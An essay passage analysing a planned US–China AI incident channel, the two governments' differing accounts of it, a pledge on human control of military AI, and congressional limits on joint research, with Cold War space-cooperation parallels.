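| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
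| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, after the leaders met in November | The presidents agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |

A crisis channel needs both sides to mean the same thing by "incident", but the September announcement of the US–China channel did not define the word. According to InfoCom's report on the agreement (2026), the announcement also gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify what information the two sides would share. The difference in what the two sides call the technology looks trivial by comparison. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the two presidents agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of "AI", a term Trump dislikes, but the Chinese text kept the old name.

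These gaps remained in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Dryden–Blagonravov agreement of 1962 was more specific, but its results were still poor.

Bessent described the plans in a speech on 10 November. Besides the alert channel, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging these practices could take the talks beyond the safest topics. General testing procedures would count as protocols, but the tests themselves and methods for drawing out a model's full ability can help a rival improve its models.

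Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement issued after the talks included this agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's general remark about human control and mentions neither a military agreement nor the incident channel. Bessent may have described a real understanding, but China has not publicly confirmed it in those terms.

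Even a signed text would have been hard to enforce. Apollo–Soyuz was shown live on television around the world, and a failed docking would have been obvious to both countries, but nobody outside an army can see whether an officer weighed a model's recommendation or simply approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Such decisions would still involve a human, so they might well satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it.

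The two governments continued to compete over the technology. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said this competition would not affect the military understanding, and that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He seems to want warnings about accidents without sharing technology, which is at least consistent with a narrow interface.

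On 13 November China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for wider cooperation in science, technology and AI and objected to too many subjects being treated as security matters, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). In a similar disagreement in 1971, Soviet negotiators preferred general wording while the Americans held out for specific goals. Specific goals worked better then, and the vague September announcement suggests that the AI negotiators still have to set theirs.

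United Daily News reported in advance that the two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade talks. This arrangement gives AI the attention of senior officials, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs or chips could stop work on the incident channel, as the dispute over martial law in Poland ended the space agreement in 1982. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, which also quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Support that depends on the two men's friendship may not outlast their time in office, and Apollo–Soyuz needed the support of two successive American presidents.

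McGuire told the same panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows, though he thought the dialogue could build some confidence and help each government understand the risks. His estimate seems fair, since leaders' support has produced talks and a promise of a channel, but Trump still rejects what he calls "globalist regulation" of the technology.

### Companies, Congress and the power to say no

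In 1975 NASA could decide what Rockwell told the Soviet engineers because it was paying for the docking system. Private companies now develop the leading American models, and the government may learn of an incident only when a company reports it. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They could then agree on when to tell each other. A company has reasons to report late, since admitting an incident could drive away customers and reveal weaknesses to competitors. Company and government interests also differed in the 1990s, when satellite makers had a motive to tell China too much.

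Congress could also restrict cooperation by law, as it did with NASA. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act in January 2025. His bill would bar American companies from doing AI research in China or with Chinese companies, investing in Chinese AI, and importing AI technology from China or exporting it there.

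Hawley's bill is the nearest AI counterpart of the Wolf Amendment, but it would reach much further because it would bind private companies directly, not just two federal agencies. A ban on AI work with China would have little effect unless it bound companies, since the government doesn't own the technology. The budget office's proposed rule on foreign collaborations would cover only research that depends on federal grants.

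A ban on joint AI research would also disrupt more existing work than the Wolf Amendment did. NASA had only one agreement with a Chinese body in 2011, whereas Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Since 2017, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety, although the Americans do most of this work without foreign partners. Americans have benefited from such ties. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks, a neural network design that greatly advanced the field.

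Supporters of a ban can cite the same history, because American joint ventures also significantly helped China's technology industry. They can also argue that officials can't separate safe research from dangerous research when many safety techniques also improve a model. That argument is strong for joint work on training but much weaker for incident reports, which need not include any techniques.

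A law like Hawley's would probably still allow the incident channel. The Justice Department argued in 2011 that Congress can't stop the president's representatives from talking to foreign officials, and a warning between governments is hardly commercial research. Joint work on verification would be at greater risk if American companies had to take part, because working with a Chinese partner could break the law. Yet verification tools need the longest preparation. The Shenzhou-20 crew's difficulties in 2025 showed that a phone call can't make up for two countries never having tested their equipment together.

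Congress could avoid this by writing exemptions for incident reporting and verification research into any ban from the start. A notice period like the Wolf Amendment's 30 days would defeat their purpose, since even one day would be too long to delay a warning about an AI agent already inside another country's computers.
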